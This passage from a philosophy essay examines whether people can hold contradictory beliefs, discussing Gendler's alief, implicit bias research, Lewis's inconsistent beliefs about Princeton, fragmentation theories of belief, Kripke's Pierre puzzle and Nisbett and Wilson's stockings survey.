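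In 2008, Tamar Gendler proposed that reactions like these come from a type of mental state distinct from belief, which she called alief. In a definition that Jenson quotes, she described it as roughly an "innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus" in a particular way. An alief typically has three parts that arise together: a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. For the sugar drinker, these would be the thought of cyanide, a flash of fear and an urge to put the glass down. The drinker believes that the glass holds sugar, but her alief leads her to respond to it as poison. The belief and the alief don't contradict each other, because an alief doesn't involve taking anything to be true.

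The account explains why the sugar drinker can find her own reaction silly, and why knowing the facts doesn't stop it. It can also explain the result of a follow-up experiment, which Rozin, Markwith and Ross reported in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* (1990). People remained somewhat reluctant to drink even when the label read "not sodium cyanide". The word "cyanide" could easily trigger a habitual response even with "not" in front of it.

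In *Do people ever engage in “magical thinking”?*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer suggests a mechanism for people's reaction to a glass labelled "vomit". He argues that the label automatically activates a threat-detection system, which can process cues of danger but not the information that the participant wrote the label herself. On this view, calling the reaction magical thinking is misleading, because the person needn't have any theory about labels changing what is in a glass.

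On this account, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent, but seeing a black student activates an alief, perhaps made up of a stereotype, some unease and a readiness to call on someone else. This is less convincing, because these parts don't always occur together. In 2006, David Amodio and Patricia Devine compared two versions of the IAT, one using pleasant and unpleasant words and the other using words about intellectual and athletic ability. White participants' scores on the first predicted how far they chose to sit from a black partner, while their scores on the second predicted how well they expected the partner to do on academic and sporting tasks. If feelings and stereotypes can vary separately and affect different behaviour, "alief" may be a name for several states.

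Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino similarly argue that familiar states such as perceptions, emotions and imaginings, in different combinations, explain Gendler's examples without a new kind of state. Gendler defends the new state on the grounds that its parts occur together often enough to be usefully treated as a unit. That seems reasonable for the sugar drinker, whose fear and urge to put the glass down come and go together. But Juliet's surprise at a clever comment needs only an expectation, and feeling uneasy as well would make little difference to it.

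Jenson objects to the other half of Gendler's account, her use of the word "belief" for the state that people can report. Gendler holds that beliefs respond to evidence and aliefs don't. Jenson argues that beliefs sometimes fail to respond to evidence, and cites a 1975 experiment by Ross and colleagues in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Experimenters told some at random that they had got 24 of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. Even after learning that this feedback was bogus, those who had been told 24 rated themselves as more accurate than the others did. To show that aliefs can be responsive too, Jenson cites a 2008 study by Stewart and Payne, in which training people in specific habits of thought reduced automatic stereotyping.

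Neither result is strong evidence against Gendler's account. Someone who hears that she is good at spotting real notes may quickly think of reasons why, such as her experience with troubled friends, and she still has these reasons when she learns that the feedback was false. Her belief is still responding to evidence, though not very well. Practising a habit of thought doesn't provide evidence about anyone, so if training changes an automatic reaction when facts and arguments don't, that is what we would expect on Gendler's account.

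### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel doesn't think we have to find a second state at all. On his version of dispositionalism, each belief comes with a stereotype, the set of dispositions that people would normally expect in someone who has it. For the belief that the glass holds only sugar, the stereotype includes:

- **Behaviour.** Saying that it is sugar, or using it to sweeten tea.
- **Experience.** Feeling calm when someone else drinks it, and shocked if a laboratory test finds cyanide.
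- **Thought.** Concluding that the drink will taste sweet and contain calories.

Some departures from a stereotype are excusable, like the Muscovite's silence about Stalin's purges. If a person matches most of the stereotype and has an excuse for the rest, she has the belief. If she departs from it in major ways without an excuse, she is in between believing and not believing.

The account treats the two examples differently, which is a point in its favour. The sugar drinker departs from the stereotype of believing that the glass holds sugar only when she has to drink from it, and even then she may hesitate but still take a sip. She would presumably let a child drink it and wouldn't call an ambulance afterwards, so she simply believes that it is sugar. Juliet departs from her stereotype every day, through the students she calls on, what surprises her and how she grades. She is disposed to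 judge that the races are equally intelligent whenever she considers the question, but Schwitzgebel distinguishes momentary judgements from belief, which involves how someone is generally disposed to live and react.

Jenson complains that this adds little to our understanding. His example is Sarah, a professor and civil rights activist who works in admissions. She turns out to reject a disproportionate number of applicants with names more typical of African Americans. If we say that she sort of believes African Americans are intellectually equal and sort of doesn't, we still don't know why she rejects them, when she will do it again or how she could stop. Jenson suggests that an automatic representation takes over when she is tired. If so, she should read applications early in the day.

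The objection is right that "in-between" doesn't explain Sarah's behaviour, but Schwitzgebel can reply that it isn't meant to. He compares beliefs to personality traits. If a man is outgoing at work and withdrawn at parties, calling him either an extravert or an introvert would be misleading, though saying so doesn't explain why he is that way. We would learn more from a description of where he is outgoing and where he isn't, and we could even use it to predict how he will act at his next party. The description would remain accurate whatever mechanism a psychologist found behind his behaviour.

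A weakness of this reply is that it groups Juliet with people who have almost nothing else in common with her. Someone who has never thought much about race and intelligence, and who hesitates when asked, is also in between believing and not believing that the races are equal. We can easily tell the two apart by listing their dispositions in detail, whereas calling them both "in-between" conveys only that a yes or no would mislead. That is useful to know before arguing about what Juliet "really" believes, but it can't settle whether her opinions and her reactions come from separate systems.

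### An unconscious belief that contradicts the stated one

Eric Mandelbaum thinks that people's reactions and their sincere statements come from separate beliefs. In a 2016 paper, he argues that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs with the structure of a sentence, rather than associations between ideas. On his view, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent and also unconsciously believes that they aren't. This straightforwardly explains her surprise when black students make good comments, because a person who believes that black students are less able will expect fewer good comments from them.

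Mandelbaum's argument is based on how implicit attitudes change. If someone merely associates salt with pepper, telling her that they have nothing to do with each other won't break the link. She needs many experiences of one without the other. So if implicit attitudes were mere associations, arguments shouldn't change them, but they seem to. In a 2009 study by Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and Michael McCaslin, people read arguments for hiring more African American professors. Strong arguments changed their IAT scores more than weak ones did, although both sets contained many favourable words about African Americans.

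Another experiment gives even clearer support. In a 2015 study by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson, people read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and damaged their belongings, and an indirect test showed that they reacted to him negatively. When they learned that the houses had been on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children, their automatic reactions became positive. Nothing in the story made breaking into houses pleasant, so the change seems to depend on their understanding why he did it. But they had known of this man for only a few minutes, and attitudes to race may be much harder to change. Lai and colleagues tested nine procedures that lowered race IAT scores immediately. They reported in 2016 that none of the effects lasted more than a few days, whereas people who give up a belief because of good arguments don't normally return to it so soon.

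The sugar drinker is harder for Mandelbaum to explain. If she believed, even unconsciously, that the glass held cyanide, we would expect her to do much more than hesitate. She should be alarmed when the experimenter handles the bottle, and she should refuse to take a sip for any reasonable reward. The "not sodium cyanide" label is also a problem for his view. Alex Madva argues that implicit attitudes are probably not beliefs because they aren't sensitive enough to the logical form of information, and a state that responds in much the same way to "cyanide" and "not cyanide" lacks that sensitivity.

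Mandelbaum could answer with another view he defends, that people automatically believe whatever they read or hear and reject it only afterwards, with effort. A participant who reads "sodium cyanide" would briefly believe that the glass contained it, and processing the "not" would take extra work. This might explain a brief hesitation, but not why she is still reluctant after she has had time to reject the thought and has told the experimenter that the glass holds only sugar. To explain that, Mandelbaum would have to say that a thought rejected in one part of the mind can remain in another.

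Some contamination research suggests that magical reactions influence people's predictions. In a 1995 study that Nemeroff and Rozin describe, people imagined brief contact with someone who had flu, either a lover, a stranger or an enemy. They thought they were about equally likely to catch it from each, but expected to get sickest from the enemy's flu and least sick from the lover's. How sick someone will get is a question of fact, so these people seem to have had a mistaken belief about germs. But they stated it openly, so it was neither unconscious nor in conflict with anything else they said.

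There is also reason to think that people are aware of their implicit attitudes. Adam Hahn and colleagues found in 2014 that people could predict fairly accurately which of several social groups they would show the most bias against. Jenson notes that participants often express surprise and dismay at their IAT results, but they may be surprised to be labeled biased even though they already know that they feel more comfortable with some groups than others. If Juliet could predict her reactions, she would have a belief about how she reacts, but she still might not have the belief that her reactions seem to express.

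### Patchy endorsements

Neil Levy's view of implicit bias falls between Gendler's and Mandelbaum's. He accepts the evidence that implicit attitudes, unlike mere associations, respond to meaning, but he argues that they respond to too little of it to be beliefs. In a 2015 paper, he calls them "patchy endorsements", meaning states that represent the world as being a certain way and take part in some of the inferences that a belief would support, but not in many others.

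Suppose Juliet reads a convincing new study showing that black and white students at her university do equally well. A belief that black students are less able should weaken, along with her expectations about their comments, her doubts about a black job applicant and her willingness to rely on old test results. A patchy endorsement might respond in only one of these ways. The sugar drinker's response is patchier still. It links the word "cyanide" to danger, but it doesn't link the word "not" to safety or the sight of the sugar box to what must be in the bottle.

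Ordinary beliefs are patchy too, which raises doubts about whether Levy has found a separate kind of state. People often fail to notice what follows from their beliefs. Someone may believe for years that a friend lives in Leeds, and that a concert is in Leeds, before it occurs to her that she could stay with the friend. Levy can answer that her belief is at least available, because she sees the connection as soon as she thinks about the concert and the friend together. Juliet, by contrast, can think about the equality of the races for as long as she likes, fully aware of how it applies to her students, and still be surprised by the next good comment.

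That difference is important, but Levy needs to say more about where the gaps will be. If a patchy endorsement might or might not respond to any given piece of evidence, every experimental result will fit his account. Mann and Ferguson's experiment would show a patch where the attitude responds to reasons, and the cyanide label would show a gap. An account of how people acquire these reactions could better predict the gaps, because how a system learns determines which information it can use.

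### Bias as the product of several learning systems

In 2016, Bryce Huebner argued that implicit bias comes from several systems that learn in different ways and normally work together. Two of them are the model-based and model-free systems that the rat experiments and the two-step task were meant to tell apart. The third is a Pavlovian system, which learns that one thing signals another and prepares a built-in response, such as approaching food or backing away from danger.

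In Juliet's case, a lifetime of news reports that show black men as criminals could train her Pavlovian system to respond to black faces with slight unease. Her model-free system could have learned to call on white students if, early in her career, the few students who spoke confidently were mostly white and her classes went well when she called on them. Her model-based system uses what she knows about the world, including which people she has seen in which jobs, to predict who will do well. Each system has learned from a society that treats black and white people unequally. Huebner concludes that to remove their biases, people have to change their surroundings as well as correct their opinions, because otherwise the same surroundings will keep reinforcing the biases.

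The reaction to the fudge fits the Pavlovian part of this account easily, since the look of faeces has signalled something disgusting for most of a person's life. The reaction to the bottle fits less well, because few people have ever been ill after reading the word "cyanide". People must have learned to fear the word from what others told them, so the system behind the reaction can learn from language, even if it can't use the information that the label is false.

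Scores on a standard IAT can't confirm Huebner's proposal about mechanisms. If three systems contributed to one score in different proportions, the score might predict any single kind of behaviour poorly, but so would a score that was mostly noise. Better evidence would come from experiments that change what one system has learned and leave the others alone, as devaluation does with rats.

Kurdi, Samuel Gershman and Banaji ran an experiment of this sort in 2019. People learned about new characters that led to good or bad outcomes. The outcomes later changed, so people who worked through the consequences should have changed their opinion of the characters. Their stated evaluations changed accordingly but their implicit evaluations didn't, although the implicit ones did change when people experienced new outcomes directly. This supports the idea that different learning systems shape what people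 say and how they react. But it suggests a simpler division than Huebner's, because the model-based system seemed to contribute nothing to the implicit evaluations.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the case of the man who rescued the children, where one new fact reversed people's automatic reaction to him. Perhaps that fact directly changed what people thought of the man, while the later experiment required them to connect a character with an outcome indirectly. An experimenter could check this by giving the same people both kinds of new information about the same person. If their reactions changed only after the direct kind, that would show fairly precisely where one of Levy's gaps lies.

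To confirm the account for racial bias, researchers would have to show that the systems contribute separately to the same person's behaviour. Signs of Pavlovian learning should predict how close she sits to someone, and signs of model-free learning should predict whom she keeps calling on after doing so has stopped being a good idea. If she moves to a workplace where she deals with many black colleagues in senior jobs, these reactions should change gradually, and those that depend on direct experience should change last. If a single hidden belief produced all the reactions, they should change at about the same time.

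Such results would also bear on whether Juliet has contradictory beliefs. Unease at a face and a stored tendency to call on certain students would override her beliefs without contradicting them, much as a habit does. Her surprise is different if it comes from the model-based system, because she could use that system's predictions in reasoning. Someone could ask her to bet on which unsigned essays will get high marks, and then to bet again after seeing the students' photographs. If the photographs lowered her bets on black students, she would be relying on an expectation about their ability that she sincerely denies having.

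## Inconsistent beliefs about a town's streets, and whether one agent can hold them

If Juliet's bets showed that she expected less of black students, she would seem to believe that the races are equally intelligent and also that they aren't. Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to describe anyone this way. Juliet is a hard case to settle the question with, because people disagree about what her surprise reveals. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), offered a simpler case, which was himself. He had once held three beliefs about Princeton, the town where he taught:

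- Nassau Street runs roughly east-west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north-south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. Measured clockwise from north, the street would lie between 70 and 110 degrees, and the railway between −20 and 20. Even at their closest they would be 50 degrees apart, too far to count as parallel. So the three beliefs can't all be true, although any two of them can. In fact both run roughly northeast-southwest, so only the third belief was true.

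### How each belief could guide him

Lewis wrote that different parts of his system of beliefs came into action in different situations, but he didn't describe the situations. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, gives examples. When someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. When someone asks him on the train, he points along the track. When he wants to walk from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is leaving, as he should if the two are parallel. We would normally explain each action by a belief, and there is no craving or need for secrecy to explain it instead.

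Egan argues against the "unified" model, which explains everything a person does at a given time by a single body of belief. If Lewis believes that the railway runs north-south and the street is parallel to it, that explains what he does on the train. But he should then point along Nassau Street for north when he is standing there, and he doesn't. If he is instead unsure of the directions, he should hesitate in both places, but he doesn't hesitate in either. A defender of the unified model has to say that some of his pointing doesn't come from belief, and it is hard to see why one answer should count as less of a belief than the other.

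Lewis doesn't seem to be changing his mind on every journey, since stepping off a train gives him no evidence about which way a street runs. Even while he is at home in bed, it is already true that he would point one way on the street and another way on the train.

Information can also be missing from a decision without any contradiction. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a power cut turned off the television, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead, and felt foolish when it didn't start. Going upstairs was deliberate and made sense only if the computer would work, yet the friend would have said at once, if asked, that computers need electricity. The friend knew the relevant fact but didn't use it, so it would be wrong to call this ignorance.

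### From contradictory beliefs to believing everything

Two principles would take someone from contradictory beliefs to believing everything:

1. She believes p, and she believes not-p.
2. So she believes "p and not-p". This follows if her beliefs are closed under conjunction, meaning that whenever she believes two things she also believes both together.
3. So she believes everything. This follows if her beliefs are also closed under consequence, meaning that she believes whatever her beliefs logically imply.

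The last step relies on the fact that, in standard logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. If p is true, then "p or the moon is made of cheese" is also true. If not-p is true as well, it follows that the moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other sentence.

Nobody believes everything, so if anyone has contradictory beliefs, at least one of the principles must fail for that person. Some logicians weaken the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer implies everything, and Lewis wrote his paper partly to resist them. He instead rejected an earlier step in the argument. On his account, his beliefs were divided into fragments, and he believed something if it was true according to at least one fragment. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained his belief that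 the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never believed their conjunction.

Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment, on its own, obeys ordinary logic without exception. If so, his three beliefs yield a direct contradiction. In the street fragment, Nassau Street lies between 70 and 110 degrees and the railway is within 20 degrees of it, so the railway lies between 50 and 130 degrees and doesn't run north-south. In the train fragment, it does. Lewis therefore believed that the railway ran north-south and believed that it didn't, but no single fragment contained both beliefs.

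We could say that Lewis believed only what was true according to every fragment, and he grants that this is a legitimate way to talk. He would then have had only one of the three beliefs, that the street and railway were parallel. But that belief isn't about north, so it can't explain where he pointed.

Bets can reveal the contradiction if they are offered in the right places. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the railway runs north-south. Lewis might buy it for 90 cents on the train and sell it for 10 cents on Nassau Street. He would lose 80 cents on every round trip, although he had learned nothing new about the town. Someone who had changed his mind would lose the money only once. If a bookmaker offered Lewis both bets together, he would probably notice the problem and refuse, so the earlier test for contradictory beliefs, which used two tickets on one occasion, would not detect his contradiction.

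Closure under conjunction can fail without fragmentation. A historian who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent claims in her book should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. She may believe each claim and also believe that the book contains a mistake. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, and often take it to show that beliefs can be individually rational and jointly inconsistent. Lai (2025) rejects that conclusion in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*. Either way, the historian's situation differs from Lewis's. Her probabilities for p and not-p must add up to 1, so she would need two separate sets of probabilities to be 90% sure of each. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) build a theory of decision in which one state of mind consists of many sets of probabilities, each tied to a particular kind of choice.

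### Saying which information is available where

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a person's state of mind with an "access table". Each row gives a situation and the information the person can immediately use in it, whether or not that information is true. Here is a table for Lewis, with two rows added for a cyclist, one of their own examples. Competent cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, but most of them say the opposite when they explain how to turn.

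| Person | Situation | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | On Nassau Street | The street runs east-west and the railway is parallel to it |
| Lewis | On the train | The railway runs north-south and the street is parallel to it |
| Cyclist | Speaking: explaining how to turn right | Start by steering right |
| Cyclist | Acting: turning right | Start by steering left |

The left-hand side of the table matters as much as the right. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who always picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Each would believe that the culprit had a beard and also believe that he didn't, yet the two would behave differently in every line-up. An access table shows where each belief operates, which answers part of Jenson's complaint about crediting someone with both beliefs.

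The two cyclist rows separate speech from action more clearly than the smoker's case does, since the cyclist wants to turn right in both situations and has no craving that interferes. But it is doubtful that a belief guides her hands. She can't use the information about steering left to answer a question or to work out why a beginner keeps falling off. Elga and Rayo suggest that knowing how to do something may consist in having information available for doing it, regardless of what one can say about it. They describe D.F., a patient with brain damage who couldn't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but could post the card through the slot without error. Her row for speaking would be blank, so she had no contradictory beliefs about the slot.

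An access table therefore leaves open which of its entries are beliefs. Robert Stalnaker, whose 1984 book *Inquiry* did much to develop the idea of fragments, counted someone as believing p if at least one of her belief states implied it. By that rule, Lewis believed both that the railway ran north-south and that it didn't. Elga and Rayo find the rule tempting but reject it. They prefer to ask whether the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour and reactions that people expect from someone with the belief. This is close to Schwitzgebel's view. On their test, it might be misleading to say without qualification that Lewis believed either claim.

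Lewis's fragments also differ from the systems that fractionation requires. His two fragments contain the same kind of state and follow the same rules, and each guides both what he says and what he does while it is active. On the train, he would tell a stranger that the track ran north, and he would walk along it if he needed to go north. So his mistake about Princeton counts against a single store of beliefs that is always fully available, but not against the view that belief is a single kind of state.

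### Whether an interpreter can make sense of it

Davidson and Dennett both hold that ascribing beliefs to someone involves treating them as largely rational. Davidson's reason is that each belief gets its content from its connections with others. To believe that a street runs east-west, a person has to know that streets stay put, that east is opposite west, and much else. If she asserted and denied that the street ran east-west with no pattern, we would sooner conclude that she didn't understand the words than that she believed both.

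In Dennett's account, an observer predicts what someone will do by working out what a rational agent in that person's position would believe and want. Dennett argues that this method gives no definite answer when the person is being irrational. He discusses Stephen Stich's example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass and gives 11 cents change for a quarter. The boy might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that the lemonade costs 14 cents. Each of these beliefs conflicts with other things he would say, and Dennett thinks such a mistake can't be described exactly in terms of beliefs.

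Davidson allows that a person may hold contradictory beliefs if something keeps them apart, so that the person never considers them together. In a 1985 essay on self-deception, he describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos has good reason to believe he will fail again, but because that thought is painful, he comes to believe he will pass. Davidson places a boundary in the mind between such beliefs. He regards these boundaries as aids to describing irrationality coherently, and doesn't claim that anyone could find them by introspection.

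Lewis is easier to interpret than Carlos. Carlos's fear of failing causes his belief that he will pass, but it is not evidence for that belief. Davidson introduced the boundary to explain this kind of irrationality. Lewis had no motive for getting the directions wrong. He had picked up different pieces of information and never compared them.

Stalnaker replies to the demand for rationality that a person's rational dispositions may come from several belief states at once. An interpreter can then apply the demand to each state separately. On the train, Lewis behaves as a sensible person would if the railway ran north-south, and on the street he behaves sensibly given a different map. The two maps have much in common, including the belief that the street and railway are parallel, which helps make them two views of one town. Someone whose maps had nothing in common would be much harder to make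 sense of.

### The charge that fragments explain nothing

This reply may be too permissive. Suppose a student answers the same 20 true-or-false questions twice, guessing at random each time, and contradicts herself on half of them. If we posit a separate fragment for each of her 40 answers, we can say that every answer matched what she believed at that moment. This account would fit all her answers perfectly but wouldn't help us predict her next one.

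Elga and Rayo require the situations in a table to be narrow enough to capture most of what the person does and broad enough to describe it systematically, which rules out a table with 40 rows for 40 guesses. They don't require the rows to match any real division in the person's mind, and they allow that a table may be only a useful model. Such a model is enough for an interpretationist, but a representationalist will want to know whether the person has actually stored two maps.

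Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that she probably hasn't, at least not in a form that matches any known division of memory. His version of the Princeton case involves a man called Magellan and two streets named after fruit. He points out that whether someone recalls a fact depends on recent use, practice and cues, which vary from one memory to the next even within a single memory system. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus could remind her of the first two beliefs and not the third, although all three are about animals and are stored in the same system.

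Norby's second argument is that the theory becomes trivial. According to the theory, people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" just means that the fragment is guiding what they do, then the claim is only that people act on a belief when they are acting on it. To predict what people will do, we would need to know which cues, habits or places activate which beliefs, and Norby thinks that once we knew that, we would no longer need fragments.

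He adds that the theory can't distinguish belief from going along with something. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat, a listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may talk as if it is, to avoid interrupting her. The listener acts as if it were true in that conversation, which is all that the weakest version of the theory requires for belief.

The last objection is the easiest to answer. The man who goes along with his friend wouldn't bet that the tooth is gold, and he wouldn't be surprised if a dentist said it was brass. Lewis on the train would bet on his direction, and he would be surprised if a compass showed a different one. A fragment can guide someone in only a few situations and still, in those situations, affect everything that belief normally affects.

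Norby's charge of triviality is more serious, but it applies fully only if each belief comes and goes by itself. A fragment is supposed to contain beliefs that come and go together, which is a claim that could be false. If Lewis has a train fragment, then on the train he should think that the railway runs north-south and also that Nassau Street does. If he only had separate memories with separate cues, we would have no reason to expect him to think both together.

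In 2008, Egan suggested that creatures like us may need real divisions among our beliefs. Our senses produce beliefs immediately, but sometimes mislead us. If every such belief at once affected everything else a person believed, misreading one street sign could spoil her whole picture of a town. Keeping beliefs in separate fragments might limit the damage, though giving less weight to doubtful signs might also do so.

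### Looking for separate stores

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, answer Norby by saying what fragments are and when they become active. They propose that when someone enters a new setting, a new store opens in memory and holds what they learn there. Returning to the setting, or hearing it mentioned, reactivates the store. The mind detects and removes contradictions within a store, but contradictions between stores can last until both stores are active at once. The stores then merge, and one of the conflicting beliefs is given up.

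In a 2008 experiment by Hupbach and colleagues, people learned a list of 20 everyday objects and later a second list. Some learned the second list in the same room as the first, after a reminder of the earlier session. When they tried to recall the first list, they included many objects from the second, but they didn't make the opposite mistake. People who had learned the second list in a different room with a different experimenter mixed the lists up less, and about equally in both directions. We would expect this if the reminder reopened the first store and the second list went into it. However, the experiment tested memory for lists of objects, not conflicting beliefs.

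Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite evidence that learned responses can return. A dog that has learned in one room that a bell means food, and then in another room that it doesn't, will salivate at the bell again when it goes back to the first room. This shows that memory depends on place, but not that the dog has inconsistent information, because the bell did mean food in the first room and didn't in the second.

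Bendaña and Mandelbaum's best evidence of inconsistency comes from a 1994 study by Johnson and Seifert. People read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where it started had contained gas cylinders and cans of oil paint, and for one group the next message withdrew this. Ten minutes later, over 90% of that group remembered the correction. Yet 90% of the people who had seen a correction still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire, for example by blaming burning paint for the fumes. On average, 4.9 of their ten inferences fitted the withdrawn story. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the story and the correction, and used one or the other depending on the question.

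That interpretation is plausible, but the study gives little support to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account of where the boundaries lie. People read both messages in one sitting and answered all the questions in another, so the setting can't have separated the two pieces of information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the story went into a store about the fire's causes and the correction into another, or that enough time passed to open a new one. If either a topic or a few moments can mark a boundary, it is hard to think of a result their account couldn't explain. Some participants may also have gone along with the only explanation on offer because the question asked for one, which is Norby's point about the gold tooth.

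The same problem affects a result about guessing. When people guess twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, the average of their guesses is usually closer to the truth than either guess, especially if the guesses are three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the second guess draws on a different fragment. But a person with a single store of knowledge who sampled it slightly differently each time would also make partly independent errors, and averaging would cancel some of them.

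They concede that they have no idea how to tell several stores from one store that the mind searches badly, and they don't treat the difference as important. Others do, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another account of why people can't always get at their information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses someone who doesn't realise that his chess move allows an easy checkmate. Schwarz thinks fragments are a more promising way to model this than impossible situations in which the move is safe, but still a crude simplification.

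Predictions would provide better evidence. Suppose a researcher had met Lewis before he noticed his mistake. After hearing him give directions on the train, she could predict his answers to questions he hadn't been asked there, such as whether the evening sun shines along Nassau Street or across it. In a windowless office, she could show him a photograph of the station and see whether he gave the answers he gave on the train. She could correct him with a compass on the street, then check the next day whether he still pointed along the track. If his answers changed in groups, and correcting one group left the other unchanged, she would have evidence of a fragment that didn't depend on the behaviour it was meant to explain. If they changed one at a time, Norby would be right.

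Finally, she could ask him to draw the street, the railway and an arrow pointing north on one sheet of paper. Once both fragments are active, he should see the problem and change his mind, and Lewis reports that he did so straight away. Juliet's surprise and the sugar drinker's reluctance are different, because neither goes away on reflection. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suppose that people store many copies of the same belief and that training changes only one, which would explain why a bias returns days after training has reduced it. That doesn't explain a conflict that survives while the person attends to both sides, so Lewis's kind of fragment fits Juliet less well than it fits Lewis.

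### Pierre and the two names for London

Saul Kripke showed in 1979 that a person can have contradictory beliefs without any failure of reasoning or memory. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a beautiful city and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating from French, and sincerely says "London is not pretty". He still holds his old opinion because he doesn't know that Londres is the city he now lives in.

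Kripke derives the contradiction from two principles. The first is that someone who understands a sentence, reflects on it and sincerely agrees with it believes what it says. The second is that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. By these principles, Pierre believes that London is pretty, because of what he says in French, and believes that London isn't pretty, because of what he says in English. Even if he is a leading logician, he can't discover the conflict by reasoning until he learns that the two names stand for one city.

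We can explain Pierre's contradictory beliefs without dividing them into fragments. He can think at once about what he takes to be two cities, and even tell a bilingual friend that he misses one and dislikes the other. Lewis knew that there was only one Nassau Street, so if he had thought about his two maps together, he would have seen that they couldn't both be right. He just never had an occasion to compare them. Someone can therefore have contradictory beliefs because she thinks of one thing in two ways, or because she never uses two pieces of information together. The warehouse study doesn't fit either description neatly.

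Some philosophers deny that Pierre contradicts himself. They say that what a person believes includes how she thinks of the thing, so the belief he expresses in French and the one he expresses in English have different contents. The two beliefs fit together from Pierre's point of view, and an observer still needs to ascribe both to explain why he recommends London to tourists when he speaks French and warns them off it when he speaks English.

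Lewis's inconsistency is a small failing, but one he should correct. On the theory in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, a rational person doesn't have to notice everything her beliefs imply, but she must be competent at logic and often think in ways that make her state of mind less fragmented. Someone who planned a journey across Princeton with a compass should have compared the maps, while someone who only walked between the station and the shops had little reason to.

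### Whether a stored value could be a fragment

Some fragments might contain only what an animal has learned from reward. Bendaña and Mandelbaum set a low standard for belief, requiring only that perception can cause the state, that it can be true or false, and that it can take part in inference. The overtrained rat's stored value for pressing the lever arguably meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Lewis's train fragment meets all three, since he can infer the street's direction from the railway's direction and his belief that the two are parallel.

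Access tables don't describe the rat at the lever well, even though they don't specify how the mind stores information. A table predicts action by assuming that the animal uses the available information to get what it wants. A row containing "pressing brings pellets" would therefore predict that the rat stops pressing once it no longer wants pellets, but the rat keeps pressing. "Pressing brings something good" would predict this, but only by restating that the rat presses. The rats that pressed the lever and then mostly ignored the chain are no easier to describe, because an access table lets information, but not desires, vary from one step to the next. Elga and Rayo warn that their tables may not suit behaviour that information and desires don't naturally explain, including some of Gendler's aliefs.

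The fictive error signal in the smokers' brains is an even poorer candidate for a fragment, because a fragment has to guide someone in at least one kind of situation, and Chiu and colleagues found no effect of the signal on the smokers' bets. If a smoker used information about her missed gains in some other task, such as advising a friend how much to invest, a row for that task would make sense, but the information in it would not have to come from her caudate.

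## Shoppers who misreport why they chose, and the case for dropping belief from science

Lewis could find his mistake about Princeton by comparing his beliefs with each other. People can also be wrong about why they think what they do, and comparing their beliefs may not reveal that mistake. The best-known evidence is a survey about stockings that Nisbett and Wilson described in *Telling More than We Can Know* (1977). Some philosophers have used results like theirs to argue that science should stop talking about beliefs.

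### Four identical pairs of stockings

Under the guise of a consumer survey, the researchers showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the ones further to the right. The 1977 article says only that they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Wilson and Nisbett published the percentages in 1978, and Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, repeat them. With 52 people, they correspond to these numbers:

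| Position | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 12% | 6 |
| Centre left | 17% | 9 |
| Centre right | 31% | 16 |
| Far right | 40% | 21 |

Jenson writes that participants "consistently chose" the pair on the far right, but 31 of the 52 chose a different one. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. The two right-hand pairs together attracted 11 more people than the expected 26, so position may have changed the answers of only about 11 people, although it could have influenced many more.

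Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, say people mentioned attributes such as the quality of the stockings, and Jenson lists colour, texture and shape. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

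### Whether the shoppers contradicted themselves

Suppose a shopper picks the pair on the far right and says that its texture is better. She falsely believes that this pair is better than the others, and she may also be wrong that its texture led her to choose it. But these two beliefs are consistent. She would contradict herself if she also believed that the four pairs were the same, or that position had decided her choice. The survey provides no evidence that she believed either.

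Jenson sees a conflict between what the shoppers said and what they did. He argues that picking the right-hand pair indicates that they didn't think the pairs were different, since someone who thought them identical might just take the one on the right. He later says that they behaved as though they believed the right-hand pair was better. This second reading makes their choices agree with their explanations, and it is the better one because the researchers asked people to say which pair was best. Choosing a pair was therefore itself a statement about quality, so the survey can't show a conflict between speech and action.

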